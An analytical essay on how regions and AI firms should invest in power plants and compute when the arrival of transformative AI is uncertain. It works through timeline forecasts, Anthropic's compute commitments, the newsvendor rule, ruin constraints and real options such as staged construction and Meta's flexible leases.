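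The note also estimates that a future in which humans keep control of AI would be worth 30–50% more if automation comes in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because a slower transition makes it harder for a few people to seize power. It estimates a lower value for 2045 than for 2035, mainly because authoritarian governments would have more influence. Preventing an AI takeover in the 2027 scenario is therefore the better aim only for someone who can reduce the risk by 30–50% more in that scenario than in the 2035 one. Experienced researchers and policymakers may well be able to do this, but funders probably can't, since few projects could absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year or two.

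Forethought presents these as rough judgements, but the distinction between people and money still matters for infrastructure. A researcher can start immediately and change topic if transformative AI arrives late, whereas a region needs years to turn $8 billion into working equipment and cannot then turn a gas plant into something else.

The premise about neglect also applies poorly to data centres and power grids. Few people work on AI safety, but the largest technology companies are already spending heavily on compute and queueing for turbines. One more buyer adds little to the world's readiness for the early arrival of transformative AI. A public body may still find neglected work that the companies have no reason to pay for, such as protecting other customers from a sudden power shortage.

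### Which assets can be finished in time

An asset can help prepare for transformative AI only if it is finished in time, so the first step is to compare its opening date with when the technology might arrive.

If the region orders a large power plant in 2027, perhaps a nuclear one, it might not open until 2037, whereas batteries could be ready in two years. Ord reproduces a short-timeline forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that it would arrive in the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after, and 24% for any later date. The table compares this with Ord's own forecast.

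| Ordered in 2027 | Ready | Chance of being ready first, Kokotajlo | Chance of being ready first, Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries | start of 2029 | 72% | about 90% |
| Gas plant | end of 2032 | 37% | a little under 80% |
| Large slow plant | start of 2037 | 24% | just over 50% |

Ord is forecasting a more demanding event, which explains part of the gap between the columns. The AI Futures Project has shortened its timelines since then, so Kokotajlo's column probably makes the slow plant look better than it should.

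If assets were useful only before AI arrived, the slow plant would need to do three times as much good per dollar as the batteries to be worth choosing on Kokotajlo's forecast, and nearly 1.8 times as much on Ord's. It might, because batteries only store electricity and cannot replace a plant that runs all year. But they can cover short peaks and let a campus connect before the grid can supply it at every hour.

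Giving more weight to short timelines should therefore shift money towards equipment that can be ready in time, rather than speed up every project. A planner who becomes more confident that AI will arrive in 2028 gains no reason to hurry a plant that opens in 2037, because the plant will not exist when the extra leverage is available. On Greenblatt's estimates, 40% of the important decisions come after 2036, when the plant could still matter, but applying Multiplier's leverage weights reduces this share to 13%.

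Leaving late scenarios for later carries the opposite risk. A common suggestion is to prepare for short timelines now and turn to long ones if transformative AI has not arrived. This works for tasks that people can do quickly, but not for a plant with a ten-year lead time, because a region that waits until 2032 to order one will get it in 2042. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) makes a similar point about work that must be done in many successive stages, like the storeys of a skyscraper.

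The same essay also gives a reason for caution about starting early. The further off a problem is, the harder it is to know what will help, which Ord calls nearsightedness. Nine years ago there were no large language models, and by 2035 the leading AI companies may be different. For the region, this favours lines and substations that could serve any large customer over equipment designed for one developer's campus.

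### Is a power plant worth more or less afterwards?

So far the comparison has assumed that an asset becomes worthless once transformative AI arrives. That may be nearly true of a book about preparing for it, but it would be an odd assumption about a power plant. A plant that opens in 2037, a year before Ord's median date, would generate almost all its electricity after that date.

One view is that electricity would become more valuable. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that as AI takes over work whose quality people can measure, the price of that work falls towards the cost of compute, and profits move to whatever remains scarce, including the physical resources needed to run the models.

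In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving estimates how long such a shortage might last. He uses US government tables of what each industry buys from the others, and assumes that AI and robots replace all human workers while production methods stay as they are today. In this scenario, the prices of physical goods rise at first as investors compete for machinery. Electricity output takes about four years to double and another two to double again.

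Power grows slowly in this model because it is already a large part of the economy and needs a lot of capital to expand. *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, the technical version, finds that machinery and metals double within months. Electricity doubles within seven years, even if the economy saves only 30% of its output and construction takes a year. The owner of a working plant could therefore have several very profitable years if regulators let it charge more, though a utility with a capped return might gain little.

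The opposing view is that fast construction and new technology would make old plants obsolete. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* estimates that a fully automated economy could double about every year. At a growth rate of 0.8 a year, capital tied up in a two-year building project could have grown about fivefold elsewhere (e^(0.8 × 2) ≈ 5). Such an economy would avoid slow, durable projects. Forethought's interview with Binder, *How fast is post-AGI growth*, lists this preference for cheap, disposable infrastructure among its topics.

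Fast growth would also reduce what investors would pay for an existing plant, even one that still worked perfectly. At a 7.27% cost of capital, a plant with 30 years ahead of it must earn about 8.3% of its value each year after running costs. If investors could earn 50% a year elsewhere, the plant would have to earn 50% too, so its yearly earnings would need to rise sixfold to keep its price the same. A region that had borrowed at a fixed rate would be less exposed, because it would need only enough income to meet its old repayments.

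New technology could lower the earnings too. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) mentions fusion power and quantum computing as possible results of faster science, but calls them highly speculative. More efficient chips are a more ordinary threat, since electricity demand need not rise in step with the use of AI. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* also finds this, using a long-term model of energy and climate.

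Whether power stays scarce or old plants become obsolete depends on more than the arrival of transformative AI. Power will stay scarce only if demand outgrows both efficiency gains and new supply for years, and governments let the AI keep running. Obsolescence requires AI and robots to automate physical work as well as office work, governments to let the robots build quickly, and new plants to be very cheap. The owner of an existing plant has already paid for its construction and will keep running it as long as the price of power covers fuel and upkeep, so new plants must push the price below that level to drive it out. It is easier to displace a gas plant, which has to buy fuel, than a transmission line, which costs little to run once it is built.

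Binder's results are better evidence for a temporary shortage than for lasting value. His model holds technology fixed, so no plant in it can become obsolete, and he expects that assumption to fail within a few doublings of the economy. Climate policy could prolong the shortage, because he finds that an economy running on solar, batteries and nuclear power would double closer to every two years than every year. A longer shortage would help the owner of a reactor, but the same policy might close a gas plant.

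Both views could be right in turn, with a few years of scarcity followed by obsolescence, in which case the plant's value would depend heavily on when it opened. If full automation began in 2028, electricity output would rise eightfold in 7.7 years, by late 2035, according to Binder's model with the cost of robots included and machines running the same hours as now. The plant ordered in 2027 would open more than a year after that, when it was no longer needed. If slow adoption or regulation delayed full automation until 2038, the same plant would open just before the shortage and might be a very good investment.

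## How much compute a firm should buy before demand is known

AI companies face the region's problem over a shorter period. They have to order data centres a year or two before they know how many customers they will have. If they order too little, they turn customers away or pay high prices for extra capacity, and if they order far too much, they go bankrupt.

### Why Amodei would not buy for his own forecast

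Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, explained his caution about buying compute to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He was 90% confident that AI would amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and had a hunch, at roughly even odds, that it would take only one to three. He was much less sure how soon such AI would earn money. He thought revenue in the trillions might follow a year or two later, but could just about imagine it taking five. Two months earlier, he had called this a "real dilemma", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025).

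Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years and was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. Two more years of tenfold growth would bring it to $1 trillion. To be ready for that, Anthropic would have had to order compute costing $1 trillion a year. Amodei assumed a five-year commitment, bringing the total to $5 trillion. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead, it would reach $250 billion after two years, $750 billion less than the first year's bill. If the second tenfold increase came a year late, revenue would be $100 billion at that point.

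Amodei added that even revenue of $800 billion would bankrupt a company that expected $1 trillion. That holds only if the company plans to spend all its expected revenue on compute. In his simplified example later in the interview, $100 billion of compute supports $150 billion of revenue. At that ratio, the company would buy $667 billion of compute and could survive on $800 billion of revenue. It would still fail on $250 billion, so his argument holds if the growth rate halves or the boom comes a year late, but not if revenue is 20% below the forecast.

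He decided to buy enough for revenue in the hundreds of billions and to accept that Anthropic might miss some demand.

### What Anthropic has earned and bought since

Anthropic's run-rate revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). It had grown eightfold from the January figure in ten months, which is slightly faster than tenfold a year.

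Growth was slower in the second half of the year, though. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, 47% more than in the second quarter (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). Four quarters of growth at that rate would multiply revenue by 4.6. In October the run rate rose by $10 billion (钛媒体, *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元*, 2026), and twelve months of the same percentage growth would multiply it by 4.9. If that growth continued, the run rate would be about $500 billion at the end of 2027, which would cover about half the bill of a company that had ordered $1 trillion of compute a year.

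Purchases have grown quickly too. In November 2025 Anthropic announced $50 billion of spending on US infrastructure, and a year later its commitments totalled $900.9 billion. These payments run until 2045, so they are well below the $1 trillion a year that Amodei refused to spend. About $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026, and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Payments average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, so revenue must rise about 45% above its October 2026 level to cover compute alone. Amodei said on 19 November that the total looked less large when compared with the company's cash and revenue, and that Anthropic tries not to overestimate demand (界面's *Anthropic CEO回应9000亿美元AI投入承诺* (2026)).

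So far Anthropic has bought too little compute. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts. Its operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million, but that loss includes a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without the charge, Anthropic would have made about $1.4 billion, so the shortage was expensive but did not endanger the company.

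Anthropic could also lose some of this capacity at short notice. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that from early 2027 either side can give 90 days' notice to end Anthropic's two agreements with SpaceX, which are worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery.

### The newsvendor rule

Operations researchers call this kind of decision the newsvendor problem. A newspaper seller orders copies in the morning without knowing how many people will want one, and unsold copies are worthless by evening. Compute is similar because nobody can store an unused hour of chip time and sell it later.

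Let Q be the amount the firm buys and D the demand that turns up. Each missing unit costs the firm cu in lost profit, and each idle unit costs it co. Buying one more unit pays on average as long as

cu × P(D > Q) > co × P(D ≤ Q)

The firm should therefore stop at the quantity where

P(D ≤ Q) = cu / (cu + co)

Suppose a unit costs $1 and earns $2.50 when a customer uses it. Each missing unit loses the firm $1.50 in profit (cu) and each idle unit loses it $1 (co), so the quantile is 1.5 ÷ (1.5 + 1) = 0.6. The firm should buy enough to have a 60% chance of meeting demand, according to its own forecast. A higher margin justifies a larger order because each missing unit loses more profit. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic earned a little over $2 for each dollar of compute in the second quarter, which gives a quantile just above 0.5.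 But this is an average, and the last unit bought may earn less.

A firm can sensibly order less compute in advance if it can rent more on a short-term market. If a missing unit rents for $1.50, the firm loses only the 50-cent premium, and the quantile falls to 0.5 ÷ 1.5 = 0.33. Anthropic's expensive third quarter therefore doesn't prove that its original order was a mistake. Even a company that orders sensibly will have to pay such premiums when demand is unusually strong, and it can rent only while someone else has compute to spare.

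The table applies the rule to a firm that starts with $10 billion of revenue and buys compute for two years ahead. As before, each dollar of compute can support $2.50 of revenue. The probabilities are invented. The results are yearly profits in billions of dollars, before costs other than compute.

| Compute bought per year | Threefold growth (30%) | Fivefold growth (25%) | Sevenfold growth (20%) | Tenfold growth (25%) | Average |
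|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $36 billion | +54 | +54 | +54 | +54 | +54 |
| $100 billion | −10 | +150 | +150 | +150 | +102 |
| $196 billion | −106 | +54 | +294 | +294 | +114 |
| $400 billion | −310 | −150 | +90 | +600 | +38 |

The best order on average is $196 billion, enough for sevenfold growth. Growth of up to fivefold has a combined probability of 55%, just below the 60% that the rule requires, and including sevenfold growth raises the total above 60%.

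### When the best average order can ruin the firm

Average profit is a poor guide for a firm that a bad result could bankrupt. With the $196 billion order, the firm has a 30% chance of losing $106 billion in the first year. If its equity, the owners' money that can absorb losses, is only $50 billion, that loss bankrupts it and it never collects the profits of the better futures.

Long contracts make the problem worse because the loss repeats every year. If revenue stays at a low level R for n years and the firm cannot cancel, it survives only if

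Q ≤ R + E / n

where E is its equity. In the slow future R is $90 billion. With $50 billion of equity and a one-year contract, the firm can safely buy up to $140 billion of compute a year. With a five-year contract the limit is $100 billion, about half of what the newsvendor rule recommends. To order $196 billion a year for five years, the firm would need $530 billion of equity. In Amodei's case of a $1 trillion bill and $250 billion of revenue, it would need $3.75 trillion.

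Caution costs fairly little in this example. The firm gives up $12 billion of average yearly profit by ordering $100 billion of compute instead of $196 billion, but it removes a 30% chance of bankruptcy. It does miss very large profits if growth is tenfold. Leases it can leave early, or sites it builds in stages, would loosen the constraint by reducing n.

This constraint matters in practice for Anthropic. Some of its contracts are take-or-pay, so it pays for a minimum amount even if it uses less. But many of its customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic is trying to reduce this mismatch by offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending.

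Anthropic also has large cash reserves. It had $131 billion on hand in October, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), and raised another $81.3 billion when it went public in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). As a rough test, suppose revenue stayed at $81 billion a year until the end of 2030. Revenue and cash would total about $556 billion. After $452 billion of compute commitments, about $105 billion would be left for more than four years of staff and all other costs. If revenue halved, Anthropic would be $67 billion short of covering its compute commitments alone. It might not owe the full amount, because $213.8 billion of the commitments, most of them for later years, are conditional or can be terminated.

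### Patel's objections

Patel thought this caution suited someone who expects powerful AI in ten years better than someone who expects it in two. If he had a real country of geniuses in a data centre, he said, he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute to run it. If banks and drug companies were slow to hire the AIs, he argued, the AIs could start their own companies or work on better AI, so no compute would be idle.

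The possibility of using idle compute for research is a good objection to the newsvendor calculation. If research makes an otherwise idle unit worth 60 cents, co falls to 40 cents, the quantile rises to 1.5 ÷ 1.9 = 0.79, and the best order in the table rises from $196 billion to $400 billion. But the ruin constraint remains, because research pays off later, if at all, while suppliers must be paid now. With threefold growth, the firm would still be $310 billion short in the first year. It could survive only if investors were willing to fund it for the expected value of its research, just after its revenue had disappointed them.

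Amodei replied that research has diminishing returns. In his view, a model's performance rises with the logarithm of its compute, so each equal improvement requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. Going from $300 billion to $1 trillion a year would improve the model only as much as going from $90 billion to $300 billion, for more than three times the extra money. Patel answered that a slightly better genius could still be worth a great deal. He is right that revenue need not rise logarithmically just because performance does. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in the first half of 2026, against $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to Kahn. It evidently found research well worth the money at that scale, but Amodei was talking about spending beyond $50 billion a year.

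Amodei asked whether spending $1 trillion a year on compute would bring much more than spending $300 billion, and Patel said it would if a competitor was spending a trillion. Rivals raise the cost of a missing unit, because a customer who leaves may not come back and a company with weaker models may lose many more. If that doubles cu to $3, the quantile rises to 0.75. Amodei conceded some gain but said the rival might go bankrupt first. A more cautious company might then be able to buy the rival's compute cheaply.

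Competition can also lead a whole industry to overbuy. If three companies each expect to win half the market and buy compute for it, they will together have bought 150% of what customers need, and a third of it will be idle even if total demand matches the forecast. They may then cut prices to sell the idle compute. If a unit earns $1.50 instead of $2.50, the quantile of demand they should have bought for drops from 0.6 to 0.33, but they have already signed their contracts. Amodei expects margins to hold up because there are only a few leading companies and their models differ. That is plausible, though margins would be much harder to maintain in a glut than in the present shortage.

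Finally, he replied that the industry as a whole is building for his forecast, even if no single company is. He estimated that it was adding 10–15 GW in 2026 and tripling this every year, which would give about 300 GW in 2029. At his figure of $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt, that comes to $3–4.5 trillion a year. He did these sums in his head, and 300 GW is more than twice the average power that all the world's data centres use in 2030 in the International Energy Agency's highest scenario. Even if the industry could build that much, dividing the investment among several companies would not make it safe, because some of them would still be unable to pay if revenue came two years late.

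### Firms with cash and firms that borrow

Two companies with the same AI timeline and the same demand forecast can sensibly place very different orders. Suppose the firm in the table also had another business that brought in $100 billion of spare cash a year. With a five-year contract, it could safely buy 90 + 100 + 10 = $200 billion of compute a year, so it could follow the newsvendor rule in full.

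This helps to explain why the largest technology companies were spending much more freely in early 2026. When Amodei gave his interview, Amazon was planning $200 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $185 billion and Meta up to $135 billion, according to Ma's (2026) *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*. All three could draw on profits from advertising, shopping or cloud services. Amodei suspected that some other companies had not done the calculations.

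David Cahn's *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* (2025) distinguished Microsoft and Amazon, which seemed to be concentrating on selling existing AI, from Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave, which were going "all in" on new data centres in a building boom financed by debt. The distinction has since become less clear. Amazon's free cash flow is now negative, and even Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). A company that borrows has to pay interest whether or not its chips are in use, and it may need new loans just when lenders have lost confidence.

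Some borrowing also moves the risk to suppliers. Forkast, a less reliable source than the others here, describes $71 billion of debt that does not appear on Anthropic's balance sheet. Separate companies borrow the money, buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. For about $30 billion of the debt, the chip designer Broadcom guarantees part of the chips' remaining value. This lets Anthropic order more than its own credit would support. But if demand for AI fell, Broadcom would have to pay out on the guarantee while its own sales were falling. Electricity customers could also bear losses on the power plants and lines built for the data centres.

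### Is AI investment a bubble?

Cahn's main claim was that "nothing short of AGI" could justify the investments that companies were proposing for the coming decade, which were for 100 GW or even 250 GW of data centres. At Amodei's cost per gigawatt, those would cost between $1 trillion and $3.75 trillion a year. To cover the top figure, AI would have to earn 46 times Anthropic's October revenue. That would probably require AI that can do a large share of all paid work, so Cahn's claim is still reasonable for the biggest proposals. It is too strong for the commitments Anthropic has made, which need revenue to grow by about half.

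Cahn also argued that spending was rising while leading researchers were pushing back their dates for AGI. This argument is much weaker now, because several prominent forecasters moved their dates earlier in 2026 and Anthropic's run-rate revenue has risen from the $5 billion that Cahn cited to $81 billion.

Economists define a bubble as the part of an asset's price that its expected future cash flows cannot justify. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, apply this definition to each part of the AI industry separately. They conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with some bubbles, notably in speculative data centre projects, private AI developers with very high valuations, and application companies with thin profits. Actual earnings better support the prices of the largest listed infrastructure companies.

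One of their main examples is Nvidia, which reported $81.6 billion of revenue in a single quarter. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Nvidia's revenue is largely other companies' AI investment and would be just as high if those companies were overbuilding. Anthropic's sales to businesses are better evidence against a general bubble, since most of these customers pay for what they use and can stop. The company's third-quarter revenue was twelve times that of a year earlier. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's investors, suppliers and customers, so some of this money also circulates within the industry.

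Anthropic's shares closed 17% above their offer price on a day when US share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Investors may have judged the company's prospects well or got carried away. Either way, a high share price lets a company raise more equity and order more compute, so the ruin constraint is loosest when investors are most optimistic.

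### What a region can infer from a developer's order

A developer can have good reason to request 2 GW for a campus that may not need it all, so a region cannot treat the request as a forecast of demand. With the margins in the newsvendor example, a developer gains on average from adding a unit if the chance of using it is above 40%. In the earlier calculation, the region needed a chance above 62.5% to justify building. If both estimate a 50% chance of the surge, the developer is right to order the full 2 GW, but the region is right not to build for it.

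## Irreversible investment and the value of building in stages

A region deciding whether to build 2 GW of supply in 2027 can also build part of it then, or wait and build later. Either choice can be worth more than building everything at once or refusing outright. Economists call this kind of flexibility a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to build, expand, defer or abandon a physical asset later.

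### Why a profitable project may be worth delaying

The usual test for an investment is its net present value, which is the value today of the benefits it should bring, minus its cost. If the result is positive, the textbook advice is to go ahead. Suppose the region's $8 billion of plants and lines would bring it $14 billion of benefits if the campus fills up and $3 billion if it does not, with equal chance. These illustrative figures favour the project more than the earlier ones, in which the region gained only $3 billion from a success. Ignoring discounting, building now is worth

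0.5 × (14 − 8) + 0.5 × (3 − 8) = $0.5 billion

so the region should build. But suppose it will know by 2029 whether the campus will fill up. If it waits until then, it can build only in the good case and avoid the $5 billion loss in the bad one. It will also lose something in the good case, because the plants will open late. If that loss is L, waiting is worth

0.5 × (6 − L)

If L is $3 billion, this comes to $1.5 billion, three times the value of building now. Waiting is better unless L exceeds $5 billion.

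This result holds only if the investment is hard to undo and the investor can make it later. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) sets out both conditions. If the region could sell unwanted plants for what they cost, it would risk nothing by building early. If the developer's offer in 2027 were final, the region would be comparing $0.5 billion with nothing, and the textbook advice would be right.

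The idea came from disputes about destroying natural land. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher applied it to developing wild land, which nobody can later restore. Henry considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974). He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages choose the irreversible course too often, even if they do not mind risk. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994).

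Waiting can be worth more than building now, even after discounting. In Pindyck's example, a factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, and from next year it will sell for either $150 or $50, with equal chance. At 10% interest, building now is worth $300, while waiting a year to see the price is worth $386. Building now gives up the $386 option to wait, so the full cost of the factory is $1,186, which is more than the $1,100 its output is worth. If the factory cost less than $642, the owner should build at once, because losing a year of sales would matter more than the risk of a fall in price.

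News about demand usually arrives bit by bit, which makes the calculation harder. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, assume that the value of a project drifts up and down at random, and ask how high it must rise before an investor should pay the cost I. If the value has no upward or downward trend, the answer is

V* = I × β / (β − 1), where β is the solution above 1 of ½σ²β(β − 1) = ρ

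Here σ² is the variance of the yearly changes in value and ρ is the discount rate. If σ² is 0.02, meaning the value typically changes by about 14% a year, and ρ is 2%, then β is 2 and V* is twice the cost. The region would need to expect benefits of $16 billion before committing $8 billion. It currently expects $8.5 billion, the average of $14 billion and $3 billion.

Greater uncertainty raises the return that investors require before they commit to an irreversible project. Pindyck concludes that stable and credible rules may do more than tax incentives to encourage investment, which is relevant to regions that compete for data centres by offering tax exemptions.

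### Paying to make waiting cheaper

The region can reduce L by preparing while it waits. Suppose it spends $0.5 billion on land, permits and reserved equipment, which lets it open the plants sooner and cuts L from $3 billion to $1 billion. The plan is then worth

0.5 × (6 − 1) − 0.5 = $2.0 billion

The preparation has a 50% chance of saving $2 billion, so the region should pay up to $1 billion for it. If the campus fails, the region loses at most what it spent on preparation, and it can probably sell the land.

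A developer could also start building and stop if the news is bad. Majd and Pindyck, in *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, study projects whose owners pay in instalments and can adjust the spending as news arrives. They conclude that the standard calculation, which fixes the spending in advance, is a poor guide to such projects.

If the region has spent S by the time the news arrives, and recovers nothing when it stops, starting now is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × S. At an S of $2 billion this is $2.0 billion, the same as the reservation plan. At $4 billion it is only $1.0 billion. Beyond $5 billion, stopping no longer makes sense, because the region could finish for less than $3 billion and own something worth $3 billion. The timing of payments and the cancellation fees in a turbine contract may therefore matter as much to the region as the price. A contract that leaves the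 large payments until late in construction is valuable because it gives the region the option to stop before making them.

### The car park with stronger columns

Engineers can also design a structure that is cheap to enlarge later. *Real Options by Spreadsheet* (de Neufville, Scholtes and Wang, 2006) values this flexibility for a multi-storey car park, loosely based on one at the Bluewater shopping centre in England. The forecast is for 750 cars on opening day and 750 more after ten years. Each floor holds 200 cars. If the forecast were certain, the best design would have six floors and be worth $6.24 million.

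The six-floor car park was worth an average of only $2.87 million across 2,000 simulated futures, in which demand could differ from the forecast by as much as half in either direction. High and low demand do not cancel out, even if they are equally likely, because a full car park earns nothing from extra drivers, while low demand leaves the owner having paid for empty floors.

They then tried a four-floor car park whose footings and columns could carry more floors. The extra strength added 5% to the initial construction cost. In this version, the owner adds a floor whenever demand has exceeded capacity for two years in a row.

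| | Six floors, fixed | Four floors, strong columns |
|---|---|---|
| Initial cost | $22.7 million | under $15 million |
| Average value | $2.87 million | $5.12 million |
| Worst result | −$24.7 million | −$12.6 million |
| Best result | $13.8 million | $14.8 million |

The flexible design costs less at first, earns more on average and roughly halves the worst loss. The size of the gain depends on assumptions, including a 12% discount rate, which strongly favours postponing costs. A new floor also opens within a year of the decision to build it, while a region may wait five years for a gas turbine.

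In the region, the line and the main substation correspond to the columns, and the generating units to the floors. A line's cost depends more on distance than on capacity, so it makes sense to build the line for the full 2 GW and add generation in stages. Suppose the first stage serves 0.5 GW and costs $2.5 billion, and adding the other 1.5 GW later costs $6.3 billion. The total is $8.8 billion, $0.8 billion more than building everything at once. In the shortfall future, though, the region stops after the first stage and saves $5.5 billion. If the later stage is ready when the campus needs it, building in stages is cheaper on average when the probability of the shortfall is at least 13%.

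### Deciding late what goes into the building

A developer can do something similar by building a powered shell, a data centre with electricity and cooling but no servers. In July 2026 Meta (2026) announced a venture with the investment company BlackRock to build a 1 GW campus in El Paso, Texas. The buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and network equipment will cost about $14 billion. At Epoch AI's typical prices, the chips and other hardware would cost another $30 billion, so about two-thirds of the total spending can wait until construction is further along. The developer would still have to order the hardware well before opening day, because memory alone can take one to two years to obtain.

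A shell keeps this choice open only if different chips will fit in it. As BTW Media points out, a company can lease floor space with no guarantee that it will suit the most valuable future work. According to *CAPLAI*, by Nie, Xing and colleagues, Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, does 8.3 times as much computing as the V100 from 2017 but draws 2.3 times the power. An owner short of grid power could therefore do about 3.6 times as much computing with the same electricity for its chips by replacing V100s with H100s. But air cooling is not enough for densely packed H100s, so a data centre needs liquid cooling, or room to add it, to benefit fully.

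Nie and colleagues built a planning model for replacing chips and upgrading cooling in steps, and tested it with data from Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. In simulation, under a fixed power limit, its plans provided up to 36% more computing capacity than simple replacement rules. The simulation covered only one site, and a capable operator may already plan better than those rules. Still, the result suggests that a grid connection can gain value as chips improve, even though existing chips lose value.

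Large cloud companies also put off decisions about how to use their buildings. At the Data Center World conference in 2026, Julianne Carroll of Microsoft described planning for a range of possible demand, "an envelope as opposed to a point estimate". Her teams review the plan at least once a week. Shen Jackson of Google said the company can do nothing about capacity due within a year but has much more control over capacity one to two years away. Google therefore decides what to install as close to the launch as it can, and designs "fungible" data centres that can take either GPUs, the usual AI chips, or its own TPUs, which often need different power, cooling and networking. Both accounts are from gentic.news' *Microsoft, Google Shift to Range-Based AI Capacity Planning at DC World 2026* (2026), which summarises a trade-press report.

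Neither executive gave figures for how much this flexibility costs or saves. It helps mainly when demand moves from one product, chip or location to another. If demand for compute falls everywhere, a building that can take any chip may still stand empty, and the region will still have paid for its power supply.

### Temporary power until the grid is ready

On-site generation can let a developer open a campus before it is fully connected to the grid. *Powering AI Beyond the Grid* (Abdelhady, Iakovou and Pistikopoulos, 2026) models a 5 GW expansion in Texas, built in 200 MW blocks and reaching 2 GW in 2028, 4 GW in 2029 and 5 GW in 2030. In the base case, the cheapest plan includes 2.1 GW of gas turbines and 0.5 GW of wind power to cover delays in connecting to the grid. By 2030, the grid supplies 92% of the electricity and the gas turbines only 3%.

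At that point the turbines run at about 7% of their capacity. Their owner has to recover most of the cost within a couple of years, find a buyer for them, or keep them as expensive backup. The developer can reduce this cost by moving some computing to other hours. When Abdelhady and colleagues let the campus shift part of its load within the day, it needed only about 1.8 GW of gas, even though they also barred it from buying grid power in the 2% of hours with the highest prices.

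The delays in this model are short. In the optimistic case they fall from nine months in 2028 to nothing in 2030, and in the pessimistic case from fifteen months to six. New transmission lines can take three to seven years, so in practice a "temporary" plant might run for much longer. In the model, gas turbines are also running by 2028, but a developer joining today's queue could not expect to have them by then. Temporary power is therefore most useful to a developer that already has turbines or can rent them. Some developers plan never to connect to the grid, which raises different questions about who pays for the grid.

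### Meta's four-year lease

The lease on Meta's Hyperion campus is an example of a flexible contract. It lasts four years and can be renewed, whereas leases for very large data centres typically run for at least ten years, according to Bisnow. Meta (2025) announced in October that funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital would own 80% of the venture building the campus, and Meta 20%. The buildings and long-lived equipment will cost about $27 billion.

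Meta's quarterly report for the start of 2026 (Meta, 2026) puts total rent for the initial term at $12.31 billion. This is less than half the cost of the campus, so lenders rely on Meta's promise to cover their losses if it leaves early, for example in 2033. This residual value guarantee lasts for the first 16 years. If Meta ends or does not renew a lease, and certain other conditions apply, it must pay the difference between a set threshold and the property's value at that time. The threshold starts at about $28 billion for the whole campus and falls over time. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reports that the guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders.

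The value of the option depends on why Meta leaves. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold has fallen to $25 billion by 2033. If Meta's own plans have changed but other companies still want data centres, the campus may be worth $25 billion or more, and Meta can leave without paying anything. If demand for AI has collapsed and the campus is worth $10 billion, Meta must pay the $15 billion difference. Including rent, it will have spent about $27 billion on four years of use, roughly what the campus cost to build.

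The lease therefore protects Meta well if its own needs change, but poorly if the whole industry slumps. Meta puts its maximum possible loss on the venture at $45.99 billion, which includes the rent and the whole guarantee. Besides giving Meta flexibility, the venture gets most of its capital from other investors.

Meta has since repeated the design in El Paso. The guarantee there starts at about $13 billion, slightly more than the $12.5 billion of debt that helps fund the campus. As long as Meta can pay, the lenders carry little of the risk that the campus will lose value.

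But short leases are still the exception, even at Meta. At the end of March 2026, it had signed $182.88 billion of leases that had not yet begun, some lasting 30 years. It had also agreed to buy up to $14.72 billion of cloud capacity over five years, though it may owe less if the supplier can sell the capacity to someone else. Like the guarantee, this agreement is expensive for Meta mainly when no other customer wants the capacity.

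Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* confirms that Meta is expanding the Hyperion site without waiting for its first leases to begin. Meta evidently believes that waiting would cost it more than the extra information would be worth.

### When waiting is a mistake

Meta may be right, because waiting costs more when queues are growing. If the region orders a gas turbine in 2029 instead of 2027, it gets the turbine two years later, or four years later if the queue has grown from five years to seven in the meantime. At an illustrative $1 billion of lost benefits a year, the longer queue raises L, the loss from waiting, from $2 billion to $4 billion. Waiting is then worth $1 billion, which is still more than building now. But if the developer goes elsewhere during the delay, the region loses the $6 billion gain and waiting is worth nothing.

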